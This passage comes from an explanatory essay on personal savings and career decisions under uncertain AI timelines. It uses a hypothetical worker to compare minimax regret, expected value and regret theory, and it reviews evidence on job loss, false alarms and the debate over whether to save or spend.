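The units matter at least as much as the forecast. In the invented figures for Ruth's savings, keeping some money within reach left her 30 months worse off if AI came late and 10 months better off if it came early, which puts the threshold at 75%. With relative regret, the threshold is about 13%. Minimax regret also gives different answers, favoring the plan with all her savings locked up when regret is measured in months and the accessible reserve when it is relative. Relative regret is the better guide here, but it only roughly approximates how much a loss would hurt. Most of the work is therefore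 in estimating *C* and *L*.

### When an option nobody chooses changes the choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that a plan Ruth would never pick can change which plan she picks. The statistician Herman Chernoff published this objection in 1954. Suppose she is choosing between continuing her career as usual and building a cash reserve, and then hears about a third plan, borrowing money to invest. The payoffs in this example are invented.

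| Plan | Early AI | Late AI | Largest regret, first two plans only | Largest regret, all three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career as usual | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Cash reserve | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Borrow to invest | −5 | 13 | not available | 11 |

With two plans on the list, the reserve ranks first because its largest regret is 5 and the usual career's is 6. Adding borrowing as a third plan raises the best possible result under late AI from 10 to 13, which adds 3 to the regret of both other plans in that scenario. The reserve's largest regret rises to 8. The usual career's largest regret stays at 6 because it occurs in the early scenario, so the usual career now ranks first. Adding borrowing reverses the order of the other two plans even though borrowing itself ranks last.

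Savage conceded that this looks absurd, comparing it to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will take a duck rather than a chicken. Anderson and Zachary show that any plan that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if somebody adds the right extra option. They worry that firms bidding for public contracts might game the process with artificial bids. Ruth could mislead herself in the same way. If she wants to skip the reserve, she can always think of a risky investment that would make skipping it the minimax regret choice.

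One of several replies from defenders of the rule is that the third plan adds information. Borrowing changed the result only because it would have been the best plan under late AI, which showed that the reserve fell further short of what was possible. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that a dominated option, one that is no better than some existing plan in any scenario, can't affect a minimax regret choice. A shop therefore can't sway a customer who uses the rule by stocking a plainly inferior product. The economist Jörg Stoye included this weaker requirement, that dominated options not affect the choice, in a set of axioms that lead to minimax regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a form of it to derive a version of the rule for choices made in stages.

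Another reply is that the reversals are unavoidable without probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a person ranks three or more plans by their regrets, continuously and without ever favouring a plan for having more regret, and added options never reverse her ranking, then she is in effect minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such reversals as the behavioural sign that a person faces ambiguity, meaning odds she can't pin down.

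Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, tried to mend the rule by proposing an iterated version. It meets eight conditions of rationality, but only for decision problems with certain features, and he gave examples to show that those features are needed.

Savage defended the rule only as a sometimes practical rule of thumb, and knew of nobody who contended that it finds the best act. He thought it tends to be acceptable when the largest regret of the chosen plan is small compared with what other serious plans could lose in believable scenarios. The student's choice meets that condition, with a largest regret of 5 against 48. Ruth's choice between the reserve and the usual career does not, because 5 is hardly smaller than 6, so minimax regret is not a strong reason for her to choose the reserve.

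Because of this objection, Ruth should write down her options before calculating anything, and list only plans she would really carry out. She should also put them all in one table, because comparing two at a time can produce a cycle. Suppose three plans yield (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) in three scenarios. If she compares them in pairs by maximum regret, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

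Precautions also need to be judged together, because minimax regret can favor each one alone but not both. In an example adapted from Anderson and Zachary, a reserve and a short course would each leave Ruth 3 units worse off if AI comes late and 4 units better off if it comes early. If she considers either one alone, minimax regret favors taking it, since her largest possible regret is 3 if she takes it and 4 if she doesn't. If she considers them together, her largest possible regret is 6 if she takes both, 8 if she takes neither, and 4 if she takes only one, so minimax regret favors taking only one. Expected value would favor taking both if she put the probability of early arrival above 43%, and neither if she put it below. The less she trusts that probability, the more sensible it is to hedge by taking only one.

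### Do broad probabilities make the other rules unnecessary?

In an essay for Forethought, Ord asks planners to hold a broad probability distribution over AI arrival dates. Even a broad distribution lets a planner assign a probability to each scenario and choose the plan with the highest expected utility. Her preference between two plans then doesn't depend on whether a third is available, as it can under minimax regret. Savage came to a similar view. By 1972 he was listing minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the older school of statistics, and he thought personal probability was the best guide yet known.

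Savage's own example shows what a person ignores by refusing to use probabilities. Writing in 1954, he imagined being offered an even-money bet that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Minimax regret leads a person to toss a coin to decide, because wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing would cost the same. Savage presumed his readers would consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment. Ruth also knows things about AI and payroll work that she would be foolish to ignore.

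The objection is right for anyone whose distribution reflects what she really believes and wouldn't change after another week of reading, but Ruth's might not meet those conditions. *Econometrics For Decision Making* argues that people commonly can't state a credible set of prior probabilities, that statisticians haven't agreed on a default set, and that the choice of set changes the decision. Savage allowed for this even when he defended personal probability. He imagined telling a critic that he didn't know his own mind well enough to act on an estimated average loss, but was perfectly confident about the most he could lose.

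There is a middle course that uses several sets of probabilities at once. Savage described it as a rule for groups whose members share the same aims but disagree about the facts. Each member works out how far a plan falls short, by her own probabilities, of the plan she would have chosen. The group then takes the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. Ruth can treat the forecasters as her committee. Say that one member gives early AI 5%, another 20% and a third 60%. With the same payoffs as before, the shortfalls are:

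| Plan | Early AI at 5% | Early AI at 20% | Early AI at 60% | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career as usual | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Cash reserve | 7.1 | 4.2 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Borrow to invest | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The usual career wins whether or not borrowing is an option. With these numbers, limiting the range of probabilities removes Chernoff's reversal, though different payoffs could bring it back.

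Savage called his group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do. If Ruth included someone who gave early AI a 99% probability, the largest shortfall of the usual career would rise from 2.6 to 5.9. She therefore has to decide whose opinions are reasonable enough to include. That is still a judgment about probability, though a much coarser one than choosing a single figure.

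### How one extreme scenario can take over

A worst-case rule is only as good as the list of scenarios it uses. Suppose Ruth is deciding how many months of living costs to keep in cash. Each month she holds but doesn't need costs her 1 unit in lost investment returns, and each month she needs but doesn't have costs her 3 units. In the harshest scenario on her list, she needs 12 months.

If she holds a reserve of *x* months, her regret is *x* when AI comes late and 3 × (12 − *x*) when it comes early. Her maximum regret is lowest at 9 months, where the two are equal. Then she reads a vivid story about a three-year collapse and adds a scenario in which she needs 36 months. Setting *x* equal to 3 × (36 − *x*) now gives 27 months, so the new scenario triples her reserve regardless of how likely it is.

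Under expected value, by contrast, another month of cash is worth holding when the chance of needing it exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*), which is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If Ruth sees a 30% chance of needing 12 months and a 1% chance of needing 36, she holds 12. She would hold 36 only if the chance of needing them were above 25%.

Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this. When a plan consists of one adjustable amount, and regret in each scenario only rises as that amount moves away from the best one for the scenario, at most two scenarios determine the minimax regret answer. With two adjustable amounts, at most three do. They conclude that the rule often replaces an arbitrary set of probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. The student's result also depends on which scenarios she lists. Adding one in which a sprint yields 60 and investing yields nothing makes minimax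 regret favour the sprint, however far-fetched that scenario is.

They suggest pairing each extreme scenario with an ordinary one and requiring the extreme one to be less likely, so that it can't receive all the probability. A household can more simply do the calculation with and without the harshest scenario. If the answer changes a lot, Ruth has to estimate roughly how likely that scenario is, whichever rule she uses.

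### Regret as a feeling

Savage wrote "loss" instead of "regret" because he thought the emotional term would mislead people into assuming that the person always finds out what she missed. In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed a theory of regret as a feeling. They proposed that people anticipate how they will feel when they compare their result with what they could have had, and that they will give up some expected return to avoid regret.

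In Loomes and Sugden's version, a person prefers plan A to plan B when the sum of

p(*s*) × *Q*(u(A, *s*) − u(B, *s*))

across the scenarios is above zero. *Q* turns the difference between the two outcomes into its emotional weight. If *Q* leaves the difference as it is, the formula is ordinary expected value. If *Q* magnifies large differences, big regrets count for more than their share. Unlike minimax regret, the theory uses probabilities throughout.

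If Ruth squares each regret before weighting it by its probability, she prepares when *p* exceeds *C*²/(*C*² + *L*²). Where being unprepared is three times as bad as preparing needlessly, her threshold drops from 25% to 10%. As the power rises, the threshold falls towards zero, and in the limit she guards against the larger regret however unlikely it is, which is minimax regret. Minimax regret can therefore be seen as the rule for someone whose aversion to large regrets has no limit.

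Regret theory is still used to describe behaviour, but Anderson and Zachary note that researchers debate the evidence for it and that prospect theory, a rival account of choice under uncertainty, is now widely used. Using regret theory as advice requires care. Misery over a bad decision matters in itself, and it could also drive Ruth to abandon a sound plan in a bad month. She can account for it by making *C* or *L* somewhat larger. If she does, she shouldn't also choose minimax regret to avoid that misery, because she would be counting the same feeling twice.

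### Which rule fits which decision

Expected value works for decisions that are small relative to Ruth's means, such as whether to pay for a weekend course, because she can absorb the loss. It also works for large decisions when every probability she finds credible is on the same side of the threshold. In both cases the payoffs should be utilities, not dollars.

She can't absorb some losses, such as missing so many mortgage payments that she and her son lose their home. A floor is the natural rule for these losses. She first rules out any plan that would lead to one in a scenario she takes seriously. Maximin gives similar protection, but following it would mean sacrificing everything else to improve the worst case even when it is already above the floor. If no plan clears the floor, she has to lower it or find new plans, and maximin is a reasonable way to choose among the existing ones in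 the meantime.

Minimax regret is most useful for large choices still open after she applies the floor, when credible probabilities fall on both sides of the threshold. It deserves weight if she could live with the winning plan's largest regret and that regret is much smaller than the other plans' largest regrets. If the regrets are close, or if dropping one unlikely plan or scenario reverses the result, she has learned only that the choice is finely balanced. She can then pick the plan that is easier to change later.

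Hurwicz's rule has the narrowest use. It suits somebody like the entrepreneur, who cares mainly about the few futures with a huge payoff and wants to be open about how much weight they give the best case. Its α measures temperament and contains no information about AI. Ruth, whose child and mother depend on her income, has little reason to rank her plans by their best and worst cases alone.

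## Estimating what each mistake costs

The threshold *C*/(*C* + *L*) is only as accurate as the estimates of the two losses in it, and so far Ruth's have come from invented examples. There is some real evidence for both. Many people have rearranged their lives around an upheaval that never arrived, and economists have followed workers for years after a layoff. None of these people faced the end of most paid work, so their losses give Ruth only a rough starting point.

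People can also prepare for early AI in opposite ways. One person builds up cash because her wages may stop, while another stops saving because she thinks money will soon be pointless. The famous false alarms nearly all involve people who stopped planning for the future. Ruth can use them to estimate how much she would lose by dropping her pension or abandoning her career, but they are a poor guide to how much she would lose by holding a cash reserve.

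### Planning for an end that did not come

The story about RAND's nuclear planners and their pensions usually circulates without a source, but *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, quotes a first-hand account from *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg. He and Alain Enthoven were the youngest members of their department. Neither joined RAND's retirement plan, which Ellsberg calls extremely generous, because neither believed he would live to collect. Ellsberg's account is good evidence about the two of them, but it doesn't establish that their colleagues did the same.

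Their fear had a basis, since secret American intelligence predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. But a new estimate in 1961 put the actual number at four, and Ellsberg lived to 92.

Skipping the plan was a bad bet even for someone who thought war likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that RAND matched each dollar an employee paid in and that the money doubled in value by retirement. An employee who spent a dollar at 28 would then give up four dollars at retirement. If a dollar is worth the same to him at either age, spending it early makes sense only if he sees more than a 75% chance of never collecting. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between 1/3 and even", well below 75%.

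Researchers have looked for the same behaviour in the wider population. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain that people should save less today if they expect AI either to kill them or to make them much richer, because they would have no use for savings in the first case and less need of them in the second. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, tested the effect of expecting to die by adding measures of the perceived nuclear threat to a standard equation for American saving since the Second World War.

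In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) analyzed telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990. People who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving at all, even after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

There are reasons to doubt that fear lowered saving. Over a few decades in one country, many other things change that could affect saving. A survey can't rule out that money trouble makes people gloomy about war, or that some unmeasured trait causes both. If fear lowers saving, the American saving rate should have risen in the 1990s, when the threat had receded. It fell instead, although a booming stock market may have hidden the effect. The bigger problem for Ruth is that neither study tracked how much poorer fearful people ended up, so the results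 bear on how common the mistake is but not on how large it is.

Followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping expected the Rapture on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Ned Augenblick and colleagues ran a field experiment that put a price on this belief. They offered some of the followers a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, payable about four weeks later, after the date had passed. Nearly all took the $5, and *The Economics of Faith* (2016) reports that their choices hardly responded to the amount on offer. Members of another church, the Seventh-day Adventists, were generally willing to wait for far smaller sums.

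Someone who cares only about the expected payment should take $5 over $500 only if she is more than 99% sure that the later money will be worthless. The believers were that sure, and it cost them up to $495 each. The sample was small, and few people are this certain about AI. But the experiment shows that certainty is dangerous because people who are certain will accept any loss to act on their belief.

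Radiology is the false alarm closest to Ruth's case, because it concerned AI and a career. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better than radiologists at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American radiology programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, though inflation accounts for most of the rise. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

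Hinton may yet be right about the direction, but following his advice early could still have been expensive. A radiologist who finished training in 2021 and lost her job to software in 2030 would have had nine well-paid years that a student who took his advice gave up.

False alarms also make better stories than correct warnings. Cash machines are a favourite example. The number in America grew from about 100,000 in the mid-1990s to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010, from about 500,000 to 550,000, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The blog veda.ng (2026) compares this with typesetting, where desktop publishing software reduced the number of compositors and created work for designers. These were often different people, so the new jobs often didn't help compositors who had ignored the warnings. Past warnings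 about the end of the world can't provide a base rate either, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

### What losing a job costs

In the classic 1993 study of laid-off workers, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used Pennsylvania administrative records to follow long-serving employees who left struggling firms. According to veda.ng's summary, they lost about 25% of their yearly earnings over the long term. The losses began before they left and remained large even for those who found work at similar firms. Unemployment insurance doesn't cover most of this, because much of the loss comes after they return to work.

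Suppose Ruth earns $60,000 and loses her job at 41. If her pay stayed 25% lower until she was 65, she would lose $15,000 a year for 24 years. Discounted at 3% a year to the time of the layoff, the loss is about $254,000, more than four years' pay. A worker laid off at 55 with the same salary and the same percentage pay cut would lose about $128,000 by 65.

For a cash reserve, *L* is much less than $254,000, because a reserve can't restore her old salary. It can keep her from selling the house in a hurry, borrowing on credit cards or taking the first job that comes up. Say that this would save her $40,000. A year's living costs of $36,000, held in cash and earning three percentage points less than investments would, costs her $1,080 a year, or $5,400 over the five years to the end of 2031. The threshold is then

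5,400 / (5,400 + 40,000) ≈ 12%

With $254,000 in place of $40,000, it would be 2%, and almost any forecast would seem to justify the reserve.

The Pennsylvania figure could be too low for early AI, because those workers lost their jobs while plenty of other employers were still hiring. If software took over payroll everywhere within a couple of years, Ruth would be competing with most of her profession for jobs in other fields, and she might not find one that paid even 75% of her old wage. The figure could also be too high, if wages rose in the jobs that remained or generous support replaced most of her income.

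### What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026 the American labour market as a whole showed little sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, though payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is roughly one worker in 770 in a labour force of more than 160 million.

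But the share is growing. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers attributed 24% of them to AI in the first seven months of 2026 and 33% in July, veda.ng reports. Total announced cuts over those seven months were 41% lower than a year earlier. The reasons employers give are unreliable. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may blame AI instead, and one that fears bad publicity may avoid mentioning AI.

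Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, an American payroll company. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

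Experienced workers show no comparable gap. For those aged 35 to 40, Ruth's group, growth in the most and least exposed fifths differed by 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points either way. Base pay hasn't adjusted much either. Young workers leave or lose exposed jobs no more often than before, so the shortfall among them comes from firms hiring fewer of them.

That matters to Ruth even though she is 36. Her current job seems fairly safe, but employers across the economy are hiring and firing less than in 2022, so anyone who loses a job may wait longer for the next one. If she moved into accountancy, she would also be starting near the bottom of a new profession. The study doesn't measure what happens to people who start at 39.

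AI may not be the cause of all this. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT existed, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and make no causal claim.

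### Fear and actual job loss

Workers expect worse than this. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 Americans in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who use it at work and 18% among the rest.

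Individual estimates varied widely around those averages. More than half of the non-users and 40% of the users put their own risk below 5%, while one user in ten put it above 50%. For comparison, about 16% of American workers lose a job for any reason in a given year. For 20% to lose their jobs to AI alone over two years, the overall rate of job loss would have to rise a great deal.

Hartley and colleagues compared occupations with more and less exposure to AI before and after ChatGPT's release. For every ten percentage points of extra predicted AI use, job postings fell by 2.7% and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. One version of the test found a large effect, an 11% fall in postings. The researchers distrust that version's measure of exposure, which is based on actual AI use,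 because struggling firms may adopt AI to cut costs.

They conclude that the fears "are not borne out", which is premature. Workers who answered in March 2026 gave odds for the period up to March 2028, but the job-posting data end in February 2025 and the unemployment data in late 2025. The results also can't rule out an extra 0.37 percentage points of workers becoming unemployed each month. Over two years, that would add up to about 8.5% of workers, which is less than the 20% they fear but still a serious loss.

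Fear was highest among people who used AI for longer hours and who used it more for tasks such as programming than for drafting text. They may be seeing early what the technology can do, or they may be assuming that AI can do a whole job because it can do one task. The survey can't show which. Office and administrative workers, the broad category that includes Ruth, use AI less than their exposure would predict. Her calm workplace could therefore mean that her job is safe, or that her employer is slow to adopt AI.

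Fear of a layoff does harm by itself, because people who expect one change how they spend before anything happens. Ruth shouldn't use the average worker's 20% as a forecast in her threshold. She also shouldn't treat a quiet labour market as proof that *p* is near zero, because the scenarios that worry her involve more capable AI systems than the ones these data cover.

### What makes a loss large

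Whether a mistake is small or ruinous depends mostly on whether Ruth can undo it and how soon she notices. Suppose she normally pays $300 a month into her retirement account, earns 5% a year after inflation and retires at 65. If she stops at 36 and starts again at 38, she will have about $27,600 less at retirement, and she could close the gap by paying in an extra $42 a month from then on. If she doesn't start again until she is 50, she will have about $147,000 less, and she would need to pay in an extra $566 a month on top of the usual $300. The second pause is seven times as long as the first, but the extra monthly payment is more than 13 times as large.

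Not all of the $147,000 is a net loss, because she would have got something for the money, such as the travel with her son. A cash reserve is easier to undo, because if AI seems to be coming late, she can invest the money within days and lose nothing further.

Rules on access to savings also matter. Mowshowitz points out that in the United States, a person in an emergency can empty a retirement account in about a week for a 10% penalty plus the tax. On $50,000, the penalty would be $5,000, which is painful but not catastrophic. Ruth can't withdraw from her account until she is 60, so saving too much for old age and too little for next year is far more dangerous for her than for an American with the same balance.

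A young worker has more time to repair a mistake, but the mistake also has more years to compound. A layoff at 55 is followed by fewer years of reduced pay than one at 41, but it leaves less time to rebuild savings. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job loses little income that year, but may miss experience that her later pay would have depended on.

### A normal life, and the case for hurrying

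Mowshowitz fears extinction but still advises people to prepare for an ordinary future, partly because it might happen and partly because they gain little by assuming it won't. He argues that living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or a month, but not for years, and even the shortest AI timelines leave years to face the consequences. Someone who lives this way worries about being unready, loses touch with people who are making plans, and finds it harder to admit a mistake as the effects grow.

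Borrowing doesn't get around this. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2033 and intends to repay it has to start setting money aside well before then, so she gains little. If she doesn't intend to repay it, she needs to be very sure of the date. Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages and accepts that it makes sense to enjoy some pleasures earlier, but he argues that the returns to doing so shrink fast.

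A small calculation shows how fast. Assume that Ruth's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, a common way to express that each extra dollar matters less. She spends $36,000 this year, expects to live on $30,000 a year in old age, and each dollar she saves will have become two by then. If *x* is the amount she moves forward, in thousands of dollars, and *q* is the chance that she will need the money later, moving it pays when

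ln((36 + *x*)/36) > *q* × ln(30/(30 − 2*x*))

*q* has to be below 40% for $1,000 and below 22% for $10,000. Few people who expect AI soon are that sure they will have no use for money. But the formula treats a trip with a seven-year-old like any other purchase, and Ruth can't buy that trip when he is 21.

The argument is convincing against spending everything, but weaker against the opposite worry, that people have only a few more years in which work can build wealth. Ruth can make up for most financial mistakes from her wages if AI comes late. But if AI ends her wages and no support replaces them, she can't make up for those mistakes and will have only what she already owns.

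*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) builds this into an economic model. Income moves from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the AI is invented, so poorer households get less. Expecting AI soon is therefore a reason to save more, whereas Chow and colleagues predict that people who expect growth to make them rich anyway will save less. The two models differ on who receives the gains, and nobody yet knows who will.

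If Ruth hurried and somehow saved an extra $10,000 a year for five years, she would have $50,000 before any returns. At 5%, that would bring in $2,500 a year, less than one month of her living costs. At 30%, the annual rate of economic growth that Chow and colleagues use to define a good outcome from transformative AI, it would bring in $15,000 a year, or five months of costs. But they also show that rapid growth could push share prices either up or down, so she can't count on that return. For a household like hers, the money is more likely to cover living costs while they adjust than to provide a permanent income.

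Mowshowitz would not object to Ruth's saving, since he recommends building up assets whatever happens. Both arguments imply that it would be a mistake for her to stop saving because AI is near, as she was tempted to do. They differ on how much of her present life she should give up to save faster. She can no more recover missed years with her son than she can recover lost wages.

The table grades the errors by what it would take to put them right, using the same assumed figures for Ruth.

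| Error | What it costs | Can she repair it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a year's living costs in cash; AI comes late | About $1,080 a year in lost returns | Yes, by investing the cash | Cheap |
| Pauses retirement saving for two years; AI comes late | About $27,600 less at 65 | Yes, with $42 a month from age 38 | Cheap |
| Takes the three-year course; AI comes early | Fees and three years of evenings | No, but the loss stops growing | Costly |
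| Skips a course that would have paid; AI comes late | Higher pay missed each year | Partly, by enrolling later | Costly |
| Pauses retirement saving for 14 years; AI comes late | About $147,000 less at 65 | Only with $566 a month extra from age 50 | Costly, and permanent if she can't find the money |
| Has no accessible savings; AI comes early with support | Arrears and expensive debt until payments start | Probably, if support arrives in time | Costly |
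| Has no accessible savings; AI comes early without support | Possibly the house | No, because she has no wages to rebuild with | Permanent |
| Gives up her son's childhood to save faster; any scenario | Time with him | No | Permanent |

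## Deciding how much to save and how much to spend now

Ruth pays $300 a month into a retirement account that she can't draw on until she is 60. Advice on how much she should save ranges from nothing to as much as she can. Many of the people giving this advice agree that AI is coming soon, and disagree mostly about what money will be worth afterwards.

### Saving nothing

Some people have already stopped saving for retirement. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, puts the chance that AI will end humanity above 50% and no longer contributes to his 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, according to *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito, 2026). *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that he has added nothing for a decade. At a London party in 2022, an AI safety researcher told another guest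 that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Paying the minimum usually keeps the employer's contribution, so it costs much less than paying nothing.

Odds slightly above 50% are a weak reason to stop saving completely, because a person still has an almost even chance of growing old and needing the money. Someone who stops paying into a 401(k) can still save elsewhere, so these cases don't show that anyone is living without savings.

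Elon Musk gives the same advice for the opposite reason. In January 2026 he told a podcast audience not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". According to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he expects AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and he thinks AI and robots will eventually produce so much that everyone will have enough income to buy whatever they want.

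In RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026), Dean Anderson, founder of the New Zealand investment firm Kernel Wealth, called this poor advice and a major risk for most people. Anderson earns his living from people who save, but others with less at stake made similar objections. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* points out that the advice is safe only if abundance arrives exactly when and how Musk expects. Fox News' opinion piece *Elon Musk says you can skip retirement savings* calls the advice reckless for everyday Americans and puts Musk's fortune at $600 billion or more. His wealth has no bearing on whether his forecast is right, but it means he would lose almost nothing by being wrong, whereas Ruth could spend her old age in poverty.

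Musk's argument also combines two predictions, that AI will become smarter than every human and that everyone will share the wealth it produces. He said that saving will be irrelevant if "any of the things that we've said are true", but the first prediction could come true without the second if AI's owners keep the proceeds. If Ruth thinks the technology has a 60% chance of arriving, and shared abundance a 50% chance if it does, the chance of both is 30%, and her savings could matter in the other 70%.

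### Spending more now

A milder argument builds on Chow and colleagues' point that savings become useless if AI either kills people or makes them rich. On this view, one or the other is likely, so a family should take the trip to Italy this year rather than save the money. One researcher who holds this view puts the chance of human-level AI arriving before 2037 above 80%. He thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend any dollar now than after 2050, though he favors keeping an emergency fund and advises against maxing out credit cards.

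Critics reply that money may buy much better things later, such as treatments that extend life, and that investments could grow enormously in an AI boom. If $1,000 today became $1,000,000 in 2040, the trip would be very expensive. The researcher answers that once goods are abundant, people will lack time rather than money to enjoy them. He also expects governments to limit what the owners of capital can do with it. He adds that an extra $7,500 would hardly change an ordinary household's position relative to people with hundreds of billions.

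Both sides are guessing about politics after AI, and Ruth can't safely rely on either guess. She has a stronger case for spending now on a trip with her son than on a new car.

There is also a philosophical case for spending now that doesn't depend on AI. Some philosophers think a person's identity over time is only psychological continuity, which fades over the decades. Saving for Ruth at 75 would then be rather like saving for somebody else. Even if that is right, the 75-year-old would still have living expenses, and Ruth's son would probably pay them if she couldn't.

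### Saving more

Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends building up large savings because the value of human labor may collapse. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* also lists saving more money as one way to become resilient to job loss. Such savings would help Ruth in the scenario that Musk leaves out, and if AI never arrived, she would have more money in old age.

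Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains one way wages could collapse. Workers need equipment, buildings and transport to produce anything. AI systems could multiply the number of workers much faster than anyone could double the American railroad network, for example. Each additional worker would then add less to output, so pay would fall.

In a standard production model, wages are proportional to capital per worker raised to the power of capital's share of income. With a share of 36%, if AI multiplied the supply of labor by 100 while capital and technology stayed the same, wages would fall to 100^(−0.36), or about 19%, of their old level. If capital also grew a hundredfold, wages wouldn't fall. The argument therefore depends on how fast AI helps people build scarce capital.

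*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that money will still exist after AI replaces human labor, and that those in power will have less incentive to care about people whose work they no longer need. That gives Ruth a reason to own some assets, though she is unlikely to save enough to live on the returns.

### If everyone tries to save more

The savings model by Maresca, in which wealth determines who controls the AI systems, gives the case for saving more a mathematical form. Its assumptions are strong. On the day transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human labor at once, and productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labor stays fixed, and each household's share of it is in proportion to:

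(household's wealth / average wealth)^λ

When λ is 0, every household gets an AI worker that earns what its human worker used to earn, regardless of wealth. When λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer controls 10% more AI labor. All households start with the same wealth and the same beliefs about when AI will arrive. Maresca took those beliefs from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The model leaves out extinction.

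| Forecast used | One-year interest rate, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 10.87% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labor. A household that lends its money out gives up part of that share, so it demands a higher rate. With λ at 1, households initially save about 80% of economic output. With λ at 0, they save less than they would without AI and draw down existing capital for the first five to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer soon.

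Maresca admits that the 80% is extreme and that borrowing limits, differing beliefs and gradual automation would moderate it. His more plausible result is that competition for a share of AI can turn a reason to spend into a reason to save. He compares this competition to a prisoner's dilemma because each household saves more to get ahead, but since they all do, nobody's share changes.

A reader of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, a plain-language version of the research, objected to that comparison. The reader argued that savings pay for data centers, so saving more could bring AI and its benefits sooner, which would make saving less wasteful than a pure race. Maresca replied that the model omits this link, that both effects are probably real, and that he doesn't mean to make strong claims about social welfare.

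In the model, how much a small saver gains by saving more depends on λ. Suppose Ruth has a tenth of the average household's wealth. With λ at 1, she gets a tenth of the average household's share of AI labor, and doubling her savings would raise that to two tenths. With λ at 2, she gets at most a hundredth, and doubling her savings would raise that to at most four hundredths. Maresca thinks λ may be well above 1. If so, people like Ruth have the least to gain from saving for a larger share of AI labor, even though they would suffer most from losing their wages. A better reason for her to save is that the money can pay her bills.

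### What worried workers expect to do

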